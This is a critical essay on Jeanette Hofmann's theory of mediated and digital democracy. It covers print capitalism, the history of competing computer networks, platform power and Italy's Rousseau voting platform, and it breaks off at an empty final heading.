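# Jeanette Hofmann on mediated and digital democracy

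## Hofmann's research and the question of what technology does to democracy

Jeanette Hofmann is a German political scientist who studies how democracy and communication media depend on each other. In 2019 she proposed a research perspective called mediated democracy, which she and co-authors have since extended to digital infrastructures and machine learning. Her work bears on the question, now asked about many Western democracies, of whether digital technology has caused parties to lose members, voter turnout to decline, and public debate to break up into many audiences with few shared reference points. These changes have happened while social media have become an ordinary place to follow politics and take part in it.

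Hofmann thinks that asking what technology does to democracy puts the question badly. In *Mediated democracy* (2019), she points out that parties and elections were losing their hold on citizens long before the internet became a mass medium. People who were already looking for other ways to act politically then helped shape social media. In her account, technology and democracy shape each other, and did so in the age of the newspaper too. She presents mediated democracy as a way of studying democracy, and offers "building blocks" for it rather than a finished model.

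### From internet governance to democracy

Hofmann heads the research group Politics of Digitalization at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, a research institute outside the university system that the German federal government and the states jointly fund. According to the WZB's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2025* (2026), its researchers study how modern democratic societies develop and where they have trouble adapting. Research groups there usually run for five years and can be extended. Hofmann has led hers since 2013, according to the career record in Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*.

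She holds several other posts in the city. She has been Professor of Internet Politics at Freie Universität since 2017, and she became founding director of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in 2012. At the Weizenbaum Institute, a consortium of five universities, the WZB and a Fraunhofer institute, she is a principal investigator and worked with her later co-authors. The institute's *Democracy and Digitalization* lists Sebastian Berg as a former member of a group led by the political scientist Thorsten Thiel, with Hofmann as principal investigator. Since September 2022 Hofmann has been responsible for a different group, and the institute's *Technology, Power, and Domination* names the legal scholar Clara Iglesias Keller as one of that group's two leads.

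Hofmann began studying democracy fairly late in her career. She took her doctorate in 1992 with a thesis on the unspoken theories behind German technology policy. From 1995 to 1999 she belonged to a WZB project group on the internet as a cultural space, and she then worked for many years on internet governance, the making of the rules and technical standards on which the internet runs. Governments share this work with companies, engineers and civic groups. Hofmann took part in the UN World Summit on the Information Society and the Internet Governance Forum, and she wrote about both the practice of internet governance and its ideals. In 2016 she published an article on "multi-stakeholderism", the doctrine that all these parties should make the rules together, with the subtitle "putting a fiction into practice".

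Hofmann's later work reflects this background. After years of watching people argue over how to build and run the internet, she is unlikely to see it as a finished technology that arrives in society and affects it.

### Technology as the driver

In a representative democracy, citizens elect people to decide most questions for them and can vote those people out. Parties are a major link between citizens and their representatives. They pick the candidates and combine thousands of separate demands into a few programmes that voters can tell apart.

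But elections come only every few years, and between them a democracy also needs a public sphere. Social scientists use the term for the open discussion in which people learn about their common affairs, argue about them and form opinions that a government has to take into account. Because millions of people cannot meet in one room, for much of the twentieth century they relied on newspapers and broadcasters, whose editors chose what everyone would hear about. When people start getting their news in another way, part of how democracy works changes, so it is natural to look there first for the cause of whatever has gone wrong.

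Hofmann observes that most people now take it for granted that algorithms, social media or platform capitalism must be at fault when the public sphere seems to be falling apart. This is a serious argument when worked out properly, though it is easy to dismiss as a slogan. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who can filter their own news will mostly hear from those who agree with them, and that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to one another. Ten years later, the activist Eli Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software had taken over the filtering. Search engines and social networks predict what each user will click on and then show more of it, so users drift into separate worlds of information without choosing to.

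Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that firms such as Google and Facebook profit by recording what people do, predicting what they will do next and selling the predictions to advertisers. Accurate predictions earn more, so the firms also have a reason to steer behaviour towards what they predicted. In her account, this gives a handful of companies power over public life that no electorate gave them. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati argues that a leader who can speak to followers directly online has less need of a party organisation or journalists, and that the followers may come to see both as obstacles. One of her cases is Italy's Five Star Movement, which grew around the blog of the comedian Beppe Grillo.

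Together, these claims form a causal chain in which a business model leads to a ranking system, the ranking system divides the public, and that division weakens parties and newspapers. The chain is appealing because researchers can test each link and because it suggests a remedy, since a country that changed the business model or the ranking should regain some of its democracy.

Nor do these writers believe that machines act by themselves. Zuboff insists that her subject is an economic logic and not a technology, and Urbinati writes of a "revolt" against intermediary bodies, which presupposes people who wanted to revolt. They are not crude technological determinists, who believe that inventions dictate the course of society, so Hofmann's objection is better aimed at the direction of the explanation. In the common view that she rejects, digital media drive political change, and the possibility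 that changes in democracy have shaped the media hardly comes up.

An older and much more optimistic account also attributed political change to technology. In the 1990s, many writers expected the internet to spread freedom and self-government more or less by its nature. Hofmann quotes a widely read 1996 essay by David Johnson and David Post, who held that the Net "radically subverts" any system of rules that depends on borders between physical places. Enthusiasts for the "new economy" thought that networks would flatten hierarchies in firms and public offices. It seemed entirely good that nobody could switch the internet off. Hofmann remarks that this way of thinking largely left out the institutions that limit power and enforce the law, an omission that looks more serious now than it did then.

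She also draws on the historian Fred Turner, who traced an earlier reversal in how people saw computers. In the 1960s computers stood for centralised bureaucracy, dehumanisation and the Vietnam War. Two decades after the war ended, they seemed ready to fulfil the counterculture's dream of empowered individuals living in community. The public has since grown fearful again. Each time, people attributed a different political tendency to the technology itself.

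That record is a problem for anyone who treats technology as an independent force. If computer networks dispersed power by their nature in 1996, it is hard to see how they can concentrate it by their nature today. A defender of the driver view could fairly reply that the technology itself changed from the open web of the 1990s to a few very large platforms, and that different technology has different effects. But that reply doesn't explain why the open web turned into platforms. The explanation will involve investors, privatised telephone networks and governments that chose not to intervene. Any account of how technology affects democracy should include these political and economic causes from the start.

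### What Hofmann takes from media research, and what she thinks it misses

Hofmann borrows the concept of mediatisation from media scholars, who had studied the link between media and society for some time before she did. Mediatisation is the process by which social life comes to take place through communication media and changes as a result. For example, a party may time its congress for the evening news, and a family may stay close through a group chat. Earlier researchers on media effects typically asked whether a given message changed somebody's mind, while scholars of mediatisation ask how politics or family life changes once most of it runs through media.

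Nick Couldry and Andreas Hepp, two leading scholars in the field, describe the history of mediatisation as a series of waves, each of which changed the whole range of media people live with. Friedrich Krotz calls mediatisation a "metaprocess", a long and very broad development on the scale of globalisation. Hofmann accepts much of this. She agrees that media enable people to make sense of the world in particular ways, and that changes in media and society are so closely tied that nobody can study society apart from its media. She also accepts Couldry and Hepp's observation that the newspaper market helped to thicken national spaces of communication.

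Her other main point of reference is the political theorist John Keane. In *Democracy and Media Decadence* (2013), Keane argues that representative democracy is turning into what he calls monitory democracy. Elections continue, but many watchdogs can now constantly question the powerful because information has become plentiful and cheap to pass on, which Keane calls "communicative abundance". In his account, representative democracy took shape in the period of print and fell into crisis as broadcasting rose, while monitory democracy belongs to societies saturated with multimedia.

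Hofmann finds Keane's account useful because it describes a change in democracy, while others see only decay. Colin Crouch's well-known term "post-democracy", for instance, suggests that democracy's best days are over. Keane leaves room for invention, as does the historian Pierre Rosanvallon, who describes a vigilant citizen who is readier to say no than to trust and has many ways to act besides voting.

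Yet Hofmann thinks that Keane and the mediatisation researchers share a weakness. They use the succession of media as their timeline and then ask what each new medium did to society. This approach gives media priority before any evidence has been considered, and it makes each medium look more fixed than it was. In 1932, for example, the playwright Bertolt Brecht proposed turning radio into a two-way medium, so that listeners could also speak. That did not happen, and radio entered the history books as one-way broadcasting to a silent mass. A scholar who now writes that radio produced passive audiences is attributing to radio itself the effect of one arrangement that won out over others. Hofmann thinks this approach obscures contingency, meaning that things could have gone differently. Once the alternatives are forgotten, nobody asks who or what ruled them out, and the answer may well have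 to do with politics.

She sees something similar happen to the concept of democracy. Political thinkers have argued for centuries about what the word means, but studies of mediatisation tend to reduce it to a single model. She cites Thiel's complaint that the concept takes on a "strangely universal trait" in these studies. She attributes this partly to political scientists leaving the field to others. Berg, Thiel and Niklas Rakowski say much the same of political science, their own discipline, in *The digital constellation*. They place it at the margins of the debate on digital society and find its focus on networked communication too narrow.

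Hofmann concedes that mediatisation researchers always stress contingency. Her criticism is only that it tends to get lost in their larger accounts, so the dispute is over emphasis and where to begin, which is a smaller matter than a dispute over facts. She reads Keane in two ways. Early in the article, she presents him as giving communicative abundance too much power to structure politics. Later she counts him among those who think media and social orders arise together and make each other possible, which is very close to her own view.

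Keane's sequence also shows a limit of Hofmann's argument from timing. If parties and voting were in decline before the internet, the internet did not start the decline, but television might have, and platforms might have sped it up. The timing therefore doesn't rule out media in general as a cause. To go further, Hofmann needs a different account of how media and democracy are related, and she proposes treating them as a constellation, a set of conditions that makes certain political actions possible without determining them.

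### The main texts

"Mediated democracy" appeared in *Internet Policy Review* on 30 June 2019. A German counterpart, "Mediatisierte Demokratie in Zeiten der Digitalisierung", followed the same year, and in 2020 Hofmann summarised her position in three theses. She and Berg published "Digital democracy" in 2021, also in *Internet Policy Review*. It shifts the focus from communication media in general to the digital infrastructures through which people now practise collective self-government. A short German text on democracy and artificial intelligence came out in July 2022. In 2024 she and Iglesias Keller published a chapter that applies the approach to machine learning.

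More recently, Hofmann has taken a similar approach to disinformation. In a Frankfurt talk reported by the news agency epd in *Internetexpertin* (2025), she said that people underestimate the political agenda behind it. She also said that it does not spread through social networks alone, since politicians supply it and traditional media pick it up. Her example was Donald Trump's claim in a televised debate that migrants in Springfield were eating cats and dogs.

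## The argument for mediated democracy

Hofmann (2019) argues that a people can govern itself across a large territory only if its members share a public sphere. A shared public sphere requires media that carry the same texts to many places, so representative democracy has depended on technology from the start. But that technology could have taken other forms, and its actual form reflects the society around it. Hofmann concludes that researchers should study media and democracy together, as a constellation.

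The argument is interesting mostly because it claims that newspapers, or the internet, could have turned out differently. This is much less obvious than its claim that a national democracy needs something like newspapers, which few people would deny.

### Print capitalism

Hofmann draws on Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983), a study of how nationalism arose, to explain the link between a public and its media. Anderson asked how people who would never meet could come to feel that they belonged to one nation. His answer was "print capitalism", the interaction of printing, a market economy and the variety of human languages.

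The printing press made newspapers possible, but it did not determine what people would print. Hofmann notes in *Mediatisierte Demokratie in Zeiten der Digitalisierung* (2019) that printers could have kept producing religious works. Secularisation, the slow separation of politics from religion, made readers want other things. Publishers had to risk capital to found periodicals, and to earn it back they needed many customers who could read the same language. A paper in a purely local dialect would have had few buyers. As literacy and common written languages spread, the market for news expanded well beyond any one town.

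Anderson also looked at how people read newspapers. Yesterday's copy is worthless, so everyone reads today's at about the same time. A reader sees neighbours and strangers on the subway with identical copies, and knows that thousands or millions of others are reading it too. Anderson called this a mass ceremony and thought it gave people confidence in a "community in anonymity", whose members feel they belong together without knowing each other.

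Hofmann extends this argument from the nation to democracy, since voters can hardly elect a national parliament unless they regard themselves as one people and can follow the same affairs. She thinks democracy also shaped the media. In *Digitalisierung, Öffentlichkeit, Demokratie*, the 2020 text that sets out her three theses, she writes that modern democracy came with demands for inclusion and openness, which influenced the formats of the media and how often they appeared. She gives much less evidence for this second claim. Anderson's history shows how print helped to make nations, but Hofmann has no comparable history of how democratic politics made the newspaper. Print capitalism also helped to form nations that were not democracies, so it cannot explain why a country becomes democratic. It does supply something that a large democracy needs, and Hofmann's argument requires no more than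 that.

Hofmann most values Anderson's account for not relying on a single cause. She argues that without secularisation, printing would surely have developed into something else. Print capitalism is her model of a constellation, a term whose use in social analysis she traces to Max Weber. In a 1904 essay, Weber denied that scholars could study culture through general laws, the way astronomers study a constellation of heavenly bodies. A student of newspapers would therefore ask how presses, publishers, readers and languages came together in a particular place, and what people could do as a result.

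Hofmann also prefers this approach to a search for effects because, she says, asking how digital media affect democracy assumes that the two exist independently, and representative democracy has never existed without media. This inference is weaker than it looks, because one thing can depend on another and still be harmed by changes in it, as a fish needs water but can die if the water is too warm.

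### The charge of triviality

In 2020, Hofmann herself raised the objection that calling democracy mediated seems to add nothing if all human perception and communication passes through some medium. Dictatorships and families, for example, also use media.

Hofmann answers in part that she is making a narrower claim, which is that representative democracy could not run on speech alone and needs media that distribute messages over long distances, such as writing and print. Her more important answer is that media are performative, meaning that they affect what people can say and how they say it, as well as transmitting it. They make some kinds of participation possible and others unlikely. Newspapers and broadcasting helped create national publics, but also an "audience democracy", in which most citizens watched and listened and had few ways to answer back.

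The thesis that all democracy is mediated is a truism, so it is only as informative as the particular claims researchers make under it. One such claim is that broadcasting made it hard for citizens to answer back, which could be false and has to be tested. Scholars who use "media" to mean newspapers and television can also say that politics has become more mediated over time. On Hofmann's broader definition, politics was always mediated, so she can say only that the manner of mediation has changed.

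### Medium and form

Hofmann explains how a medium can both open and close possibilities by using a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who had adapted it from the psychologist Fritz Heider. For Luhmann, a medium is an open range of possibilities, and a form is a particular arrangement that people realise from it. English, for instance, is a medium, and its sentences are forms. Nobody hears the whole language, only sentences, each of which briefly combines a few words and leaves them free for use in others. Similarly, people don't see the whole range of possible computer networks, only the networks that somebody has built.

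The distinction between medium and form depends on one's point of view. Hofmann treats language as the medium from which sentences and even writing emerge, but elsewhere she lists language itself among the forms. This will annoy readers who want to classify everything as one or the other. It is less of a problem if one takes the distinction as advice to ask what else people could have made from the same materials as an existing arrangement.

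She combines it with the philosopher Christoph Hubig's description of technology as a "space of possibilities". Hubig calls this space structured, which rules out the idea that people can make anything they like of a technology. Hofmann agrees that analogue and digital media differ materially, but denies that these differences alone can explain how the internet developed or how people use it. People explore the space by trying things out, and what succeeds or fails gradually shapes their general sense of what they can do in the world.

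Brecht's two-way radio is Hofmann's first example of a form that nobody put into practice. He imagined a huge system of channels that would connect isolated listeners with one another. Broadcasting from one sender to many receivers was thus only one possible form of radio. His essay became popular again in the early days of the internet. The essay is evidence that somebody could imagine a different radio, but not that anyone could have built and paid for one on a national scale.

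Hofmann's position resembles research on "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an object offers a user, as a chair offers a seat. In the English article she sets the concept aside because researchers who use it tend to study specific objects, whereas she wants to connect media with changes in whole societies. In the German version she uses it with little reservation, so her approach seems to differ from that research mainly in scale.

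Hofmann distances herself more from technological determinism, but she does not adopt its opposite, social constructivism, which explains technology by social and cultural influences. She draws on a pragmatist tradition going back to John Dewey, whose adherents give priority to neither technology nor society and ask what objects, rules and people each contribute to a social order.

### The networks that might have won

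Hofmann takes the early history of computer networks as a case in which people did more than imagine an alternative. Many networks existed in the 1970s, and most were incompatible. By about 1990, in her account, two models remained.

Computer engineers wanted a general-purpose network that would move data between machines and let others decide what the data was for. David Clark, who has helped design the internet since the mid-1970s, recalls in *The Contingent Internet* (2016) how strange this seemed to telephone engineers. They had built a system to carry calls, and they asked how anyone could design a network without knowing its purpose.

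The national post and telephone administrations preferred to extend what they already ran. They planned linked national networks under central control, with services that they would choose and charge for. Hofmann counts the international Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) standards as part of this model, along with two services for the general public, Minitel in France and Bildschirmtext (BTX) in West Germany. Users would sit at "dumb terminals", which had little computing power of their own, and call up licensed information or order goods. The sources for Museumsstiftung Post und Telekommunikation's online exhibition *"Bildschirmtext," a videotex system* include a 1980 BTX magazine for "tele leser", or tele-readers.

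The two networks were therefore designed for different kinds of users. The planners of the public network promised every citizen a connection on equal terms and decided in advance what citizens would want from it. The designers of the general-purpose network assumed that users had computers and would think of their own uses for it.

Most observers expected the public model to win because governments backed the postal administrations. Even in the United States, many regarded the internet as a stopgap until the telephone companies introduced a proper data network. Hofmann denies that the internet won because it was technically better. From the 1980s, governments privatised telephone networks and opened them to competition, after which an administration could no longer impose a data network by decree.

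She connects this with a wider change. After the Second World War, western societies had relied on a protective welfare state, mass parties, trade unions and fairly stable class loyalties, an order that the sociologist Peter Wagner calls organised modernity. By the end of the century, people placed more value on individual freedom and cultural variety, and markets had expanded beyond national borders. Hofmann sees the public network as an expression of the older order and calls the internet a child of late modernity. The engineers who set the internet's standards had a motto that began "We reject kings, presidents, and voting".

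Historians support her on the main point. Matthias Röhr, in *Gebremste Vernetzung* (2018), writes that until the 1990s little suggested that the internet's protocol would prevail. He also shows that under the telephone monopoly, until 1986, West Germans who connected their own modem to the telephone line risked up to five years in prison, and a legal modem cost at least 50 marks a month to rent. American regulators had ruled in 1968 that AT&T could not simply ban other firms' equipment from its network. By the late 1980s almost every small American town had at least one electronic bulletin board, and teenagers ran many of them from their bedrooms. These boards were not the internet, but they show how much the law could affect who got to experiment with computers as media.

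Her picture of the losing side is less accurate. According to the historian Andrew Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, representatives of the British computer industry, not the post offices, proposed OSI in 1977, with French and American support, partly to enable competition with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Its first chairman wanted to connect computers as equals, not dumb terminals to a central computer. Telephone engineers joined later. The two camps could not agree on how to send data, so they wrote both methods into the standard.

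Minitel does not quite fit either. Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll, in IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, describe it as a public platform for private innovation. The French administration ran the network and the billing, but outside firms ran their own machines and offered more than 20,000 services. The network did not favour one service over another. Many of the most profitable services were chat rooms, so the supposed tele-readers spent much of their time writing to each other. Still, the state had to approve each host computer, and hosts could connect to each other only through the central network. Hofmann claims that a state-planned network would have ruled out the World Wide Web for technical reasons. That restriction on connections makes her claim plausible for Minitel, but Russell's account contains no evidence that OSI would have ruled out the Web.

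BTX comes closest to her description. The West German post office planned it centrally for use with the television set, and its market researchers expected up to a million users within three years. BTX had fewer than 100,000 connections at the end of 1987. Hagen Schönrich finds in *Mit der Post in die Zukunft* (2021) that, despite the central planning, the post office had no direct control over content and had to watch erotic services flourish. BTX began to offer internet access in 1995 under the name T-Online and passed a million users the next year.

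Russell's explanation of the outcome also differs from Hofmann's. Computer makers, European governments and, from 1985, the US Defense Department backed OSI. But anyone with an interest could help write the standards, including IBM, whose representatives skilfully steered the talks to suit the company, and the work dragged on. Meanwhile the US government paid researchers to build the internet protocols into popular operating systems, and in 1983 it forced its contractors to adopt them. Firms could then use those protocols for free, but had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards one at a time.

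So the internet owed a great deal to public money and official orders, which doesn't fit well with the view that it was the network of a society that had turned away from the state. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn also published its basic design in 1974, well before European governments began to liberalise telephones. Liberalisation can help to explain why the internet spread, but not why engineers designed it as they did. Clark coined the motto in July 1992, when internet engineers were in revolt against their own leaders, who had favoured a protocol from OSI. Dave Crocker (2013), in a reply to *OSI*, says that the protocol had a fair chance and that the leaders provoked the anger by choosing it before the community had finished its evaluation. The motto therefore seems to have come more from a quarrel about authority among internet engineers than from opposition to the telephone world.

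Hofmann admits that she is simplifying and presents the two networks as ideal types, which scholars deliberately exaggerate to make a contrast visible. The comparison strengthens her claim that things could have gone differently, since the real alternatives were more numerous and more open than she suggests. However, Clark thinks it highly improbable that the world would have ended up without a global computer network, and believes only its form could have been different. Hofmann's claim that the internet carries the signature of late modernity needs more qualification. It also tilts her account towards society as the explanation, although she set out to give neither side priority.

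### How far an entrenched form stays open

Even if the internet could easily have been different in 1985, people who go online today have to use the one that exists. The choices engineers and governments made then are fixed conditions for later users, and may constrain them much as a cause would.

Networks are especially prone to this. *OSI*, Noel Chiappa's (2013) reply to Russell's article, stresses that the internet protocols had a head start, and that people gain more from joining a network that already has many members. This advantage persists once a network dominates. In 1996, internet engineers defined a new version of their core protocol to overcome limits in the old one. In 2013 it carried about 1 percent of traffic. Its share has grown a great deal since, but the change has taken decades even though the engineers wanted it.

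Hofmann replies that the struggle over the internet's form never really ended. Her main example is net neutrality, the principle that companies that carry internet traffic should treat all of it alike. In Clark's view, the dispute is about whether those companies must offer an open platform to everyone or may favour certain services on lines they paid for. The telephone companies raised much the same question decades earlier. The US Federal Communications Commission adopted neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal court struck them down in January 2025. Hofmann also notes that mobile phones have tied devices, operating systems and applications more closely together, under more commercial control.

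This answers anyone who thinks of the internet as finished, but it answers the objection less well. Neutrality rules govern the terms on which companies carry data, and the data kept travelling in much the same way through all these reversals. Hofmann herself grants that the infrastructure for transmitting it looks fairly stable. Not everyone can take part in the renegotiation, either. Ordinary users had little say in bringing fast internet connections into homes. In the 1990s a telephone executive told Clark, "If we don't come to your party, you don't have a party." According to Clark, the connections came largely because of competition from cable television companies.

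Luhmann's view that every form is reversible leaves out how long a reversal takes and who has the resources to bring one about. Hofmann would need some way to compare forms on these points, because two of her claims are in tension. To show that mediated democracy is more than a truism, she says that media make some kinds of participation unlikely. But she also stresses that the forms of media remain open, because she wants to show that media do not determine politics. The more firmly a medium shuts out certain kinds of participation, the harder it is to maintain that people are free to change it.

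The conflict eases when one considers the period under study. A researcher studying a single election campaign can treat the network as fixed and reasonably ask how it affects voters. Hofmann's questions about the network's origins are more useful in a study of fifty years, because governments, companies and users have helped to make the network over that time.

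## Political agency, the public sphere and digital democracy

What ordinary users do with the internet has helped to shape the services that run on it, although they did not design the internet itself. Hofmann is particularly interested in what they do politically. She uses "political agency", or more usually "democratic agency", to mean roughly people's ability to act on their common affairs, whether through institutions such as parties and elections or outside them.

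### From voting to other ways of taking part

In her expert report for *Digitalisierung und Engagement* (2021), by Embacher, Milovanovic and colleagues, Hofmann recalls that until the late 1960s political participation chiefly meant voting and belonging to a party. People who demonstrated or formed local citizens' groups had to fight for these activities to count as participation. She sees a similar shift today in what counts as political action and draws on several other scholars to describe it.

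Rosanvallon's vigilant citizen is central to Hofmann's description. He argues that as people came to trust politicians less, they began to use the public sphere to watch them, judge them and expose their failings. He calls this power "negative sovereignty", because citizens can use it to stop a government more easily than to direct one. For instance, a campaign may force a minister to drop a bill even if the campaigners cannot agree on a better one.

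Watching and objecting take less commitment than party work, and social media have made them easier still. The political scientist Helen Margetts describes "tiny acts of participation", such as sharing a post about a political issue or signing an online petition. She thinks these acts matter because other people can see them. Someone who sees that thousands have signed a petition has more reason to think it might succeed, and so to sign it. Critics dismiss such acts as "slacktivism", which they say gives people a feeling of influence and little else. Hofmann concedes that a large mobilisation remains unlikely, but the few campaigns that take off can grow very quickly.

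The political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg call this kind of organising "connective action". In traditional collective action, an organisation such as a trade union recruits members, gives them a common identity and coordinates what they do. In connective action, people spread a cause through their own social networks, in their own words, without having to join an organisation. Hofmann's examples include Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion, which spread across many countries with little formal organisation. She adds that such movements are hard to predict and often short-lived.

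Parties have responded by becoming more like movements. Some let supporters who are not members help choose a leader or write a manifesto, and they attach less importance to long service. Newer "platform parties" try to replace much of the party bureaucracy with software that members use to debate and vote.

Hofmann calls digital media a "training ground" for new forms of democratic agency. She takes the term from the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, who sees media as places where people practise new ways of acting and, in doing so, become different kinds of people. In his example, computer users get into the habit of seeing options everywhere and choosing among them. Hofmann suggests that young people online are trying out the cultural, economic and political freedoms that their parents and grandparents won. This practice is not necessarily good for democracy. She notes that the new right,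 which the mass media had largely marginalised, was among the first political forces to use the internet effectively.

The idea of a training ground helps explain how media can change politics without determining it. People who get used to quick, visible results online may come to expect them from a parliament. However, Hofmann supports the idea mainly with examples of movements and parties, which show that people experiment online but not that they carry the habits into the rest of their political lives.

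Her expert report for Embacher and colleagues also contains figures that suggest a slower change. They come from a survey of young people for a 2020 report on civic engagement that she co-wrote. Almost 64 percent had been socially or politically active in the past year, but only about 22 percent were active digitally. Nearly two thirds said they were active in a traditional club, association or party.

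### The changed public sphere

Hofmann explains in the expert report that when someone reads an article online, cookies can record where the reader is, how long they stay, which links they click and what they read next. Companies use these records to personalise the news that the reader sees in future. Likes and shares also affect what other people see. Hofmann calls today's publics "generative" because, unlike readers of a printed newspaper, online audiences help to sort and rank the news as they read it, mostly without meaning to.

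Because the selection of news varies from person to person, people can no longer assume, as Anderson's newspaper readers could, that everyone else has seen the same stories. Hofmann thinks Anderson's imagined national community is turning into many imagined publics, which need not match the citizens of any state. A climate activist in Berlin may have more news in common with activists in Sydney than with her neighbours. This makes it easier to organise across borders, but harder for a parliament's voters to argue about the same things.

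Until about 2000, according to Hofmann, the mass media in western democracies had a near monopoly on deciding which people and ideas mattered. Publishing was expensive, so few organisations could do it, and they controlled their own channels. Critics often objected to this power and to the closeness between journalists and politicians. Looking back, Hofmann thinks the old media also steadied democracy, since even their harshest criticism usually targeted politicians, not democracy itself.

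Platforms have become gatekeepers too. They let almost anyone publish, but their ranking systems affect what most people notice. An editor's judgement of what is important competes with whatever gets clicks. Publishers who want to reach young readers have to offer their work on the platforms. Hofmann observes that this journalism makes the platforms more attractive and so damages the publishers' own business.

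Platforms also profit from political talk differently from publishers under print capitalism, who sold news to readers. Platforms manage exchanges between users and get them to communicate in a few standard ways, such as likes, shares and friend requests, which software can count. Companies can make money from the resulting data, so in Hofmann's account, citizens who discuss politics online help produce economic value for the platform's owner.

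### Digital democracy and its four domains

In *Digital democracy*, Berg and Hofmann (2021) bring these changes together under a new term, digital democracy, which they define as the link between collective self-government and the digital infrastructures through which people practise it. They use the term in two senses. In the analytical sense, it refers to the study of how the use of digital technology may influence democratic institutions and practices. This wording is closer to the language of effects than that of Hofmann's 2019 article. In the normative sense, it presents democracy as a form of organisation that is never finished, partly because people disagree about what freedom, equality and popular sovereignty require.

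They also divide the idea's history into three periods. In the 1980s, supporters of electronic democracy hoped that two-way cable television would let citizens hold town hall meetings at a distance. In the 1990s, advocates of virtual democracy wanted people to govern themselves in a cyberspace beyond the reach of states, which the activist John Perry Barlow declared independent in 1996. After 2000, blogs, podcasts and other "web 2.0" services let many more people publish, and reformers hoped for mass participation within representative democracy. These services spread with business models that turned private life into a commodity.

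Berg and Hofmann find the hope for more direct democracy in all three periods. People placed it in cable television, cyberspace and blogs, which suggests that it came more from dissatisfaction with representation than from any one technology. This supports Hofmann's view that political change can come before the media that people use to pursue it.

Berg and Hofmann divide the present into four domains. Their main example for government and citizenship is Barcelona, which has used digital platforms to involve residents in local decisions. They contrast such projects with "data democracy", in which officials would try to learn what people want by analysing data about them. On the public sphere, they point out that tweets and hashtags now count as expressions of public opinion. Their examples of new forms of participation and representation include the American campaign group MoveOn, whose supporters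 pay for lobbying through many online donations.

The remaining domain, domination and rights, concerns who controls the infrastructure and what protects its users. Many governments require platforms to remove unlawful posts once someone reports them. This leaves part of the enforcement of the law to private companies, and Berg and Hofmann think it is unclear how the public can hold these companies accountable for it.

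### Re-intermediation and the Rousseau platform

Berg and Hofmann argue that new intermediaries replace old ones such as journalists and party officials, a process they call re-intermediation. Many people believe instead that the internet removes intermediaries, which scholars call disintermediation. Italy's Rousseau platform, which Berg and Hofmann mention only in passing, is a good test of their argument because the people behind it promised to do without intermediaries.

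Grillo founded the Five Star Movement in 2009 with Gianroberto Casaleggio, a digital entrepreneur. The party's platform, launched in 2016, was named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the philosopher who held that citizens with elected representatives are free only while they vote. Casaleggio's son Davide ran the platform after his father's death. Davide wrote that the internet had made established parties "obsolete and uneconomic", and in *Platform Vs. Party Politics*, Gardels quoted this line to him in an interview.

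According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Rousseau*, an association rather than the party owned the platform, and the code was not open source, so members could not inspect how it handled their votes. Davide Casaleggio held no formal position in the party, but Giacomini's *To Be or Not to Be 'Rousseauian'* (2022) treats him as one of its leaders because the platform was so important to the party.

Members could apparently decide a great deal, since they could propose laws, discuss and amend proposals, choose candidates and vote on party policy. The Local's *The Five Star voting platform that could thwart Italy's coalition deal* describes a vote on whether the party should enter a national government. Civic Tech Field Guide counts 195,000 certified users, 112,000 of them with voting rights, and more than 340 consultations. Reuters reported in *Italy's 5-Star splits with web platform as it heads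 towards mainstream* (2021) that the party had based all its main decisions on online votes.

But members had much less control over what they voted on. The New Statesman reported that they could only answer yes or no to questions, and that party power-brokers decided the candidate lists. Privacy International's *The failures of the Five Star Movement's Rousseau* likewise describes members choosing among approved candidates. Under the party's 2017 statute, Grillo or the party's political leader had five days to demand that members vote again, and didn't have to give a reason.

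The voting was not secure either. The ballot was not secret, since the database recorded each person's votes, and a student hacked the platform several times in 2017. Italy's data protection authority fined the association 50,000 euros in 2019 because the platform was vulnerable to hackers (Associated Press, 2019).

The party and the platform separated in April 2021. Casaleggio had complained for months that the party's members of parliament were not paying the 1.3 million euros a year he said Rousseau needed, and party figures accused him of interfering in their decisions. Without its members' contact details, the party would have had to rebuild its membership from scratch. *Italy's failed digital democracy dream is a warning*, a Wired report from June 2021, recounts that Casaleggio long refused to hand over the details, arguing that the party had no legal representative. The data protection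 authority finally ordered him to do so.

So a party that had promised to connect citizens directly with government needed a state authority's help to contact its own members. The dispute fits the idea of re-intermediation well, because Rousseau had taken over work that branches and officials do in other parties, and the people who controlled it gained some of the power that goes with that work.

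In August 2021 the party adopted a new statute with a president and a national council, much like other parties. It replaced Rousseau with SkyVote, an outside company's service that members can use only to vote. The party still holds online ballots, and Socialism Today's *Italian lessons* mentions a later ballot in which members defined the party as "independent progressives".

Giacomini also concludes that the party had found a new form of representation, not escaped it. He puts more weight on a general cause, most people's limited time and attention for politics. One party's quarrel with its supplier cannot show that direct democracy online has to fail. The party could have avoided this dispute if it had owned the software and the membership list, but it would still have needed somebody to draft the questions, and that person would also have been a go-between.

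### Who controls the training ground

The Rousseau case also complicates Hofmann's description of digital media as a place for experiment, which may be too generous if a platform's owner controls the software and the records. Users of Facebook and YouTube do not even have a party statute to appeal to. A critic could say that Hofmann's emphasis on openness leads her to underrate the companies' power.

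Berg and Hofmann describe platforms as private governors that affect how people form opinions and govern themselves. They do not assume that states will restrain these companies, since police and intelligence services want the companies' data and governments rely on them to enforce the law.

In her expert report for Embacher and colleagues, Hofmann writes that platforms have power well beyond the gatekeeping of the old media, because they also set the rules by which people talk to each other. She recommends a legal framework, wide access to the platforms' data, and supervision, for example by "platform councils" in which social groups would have a voice.

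A narrower form of the objection still holds. Berg and Hofmann treat domination as one domain among four, but a platform's owner can affect all four, including which campaigns find an audience and what a party's members can propose. Hofmann writes that people shape technology to differing degrees. This qualification is important, but to use it, a researcher would have to compare how much a teenager, a government and Facebook can each change. Otherwise it is hard to tell when users are experimenting freely and when they are practising only what suits the owner.

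### From voice to decisions

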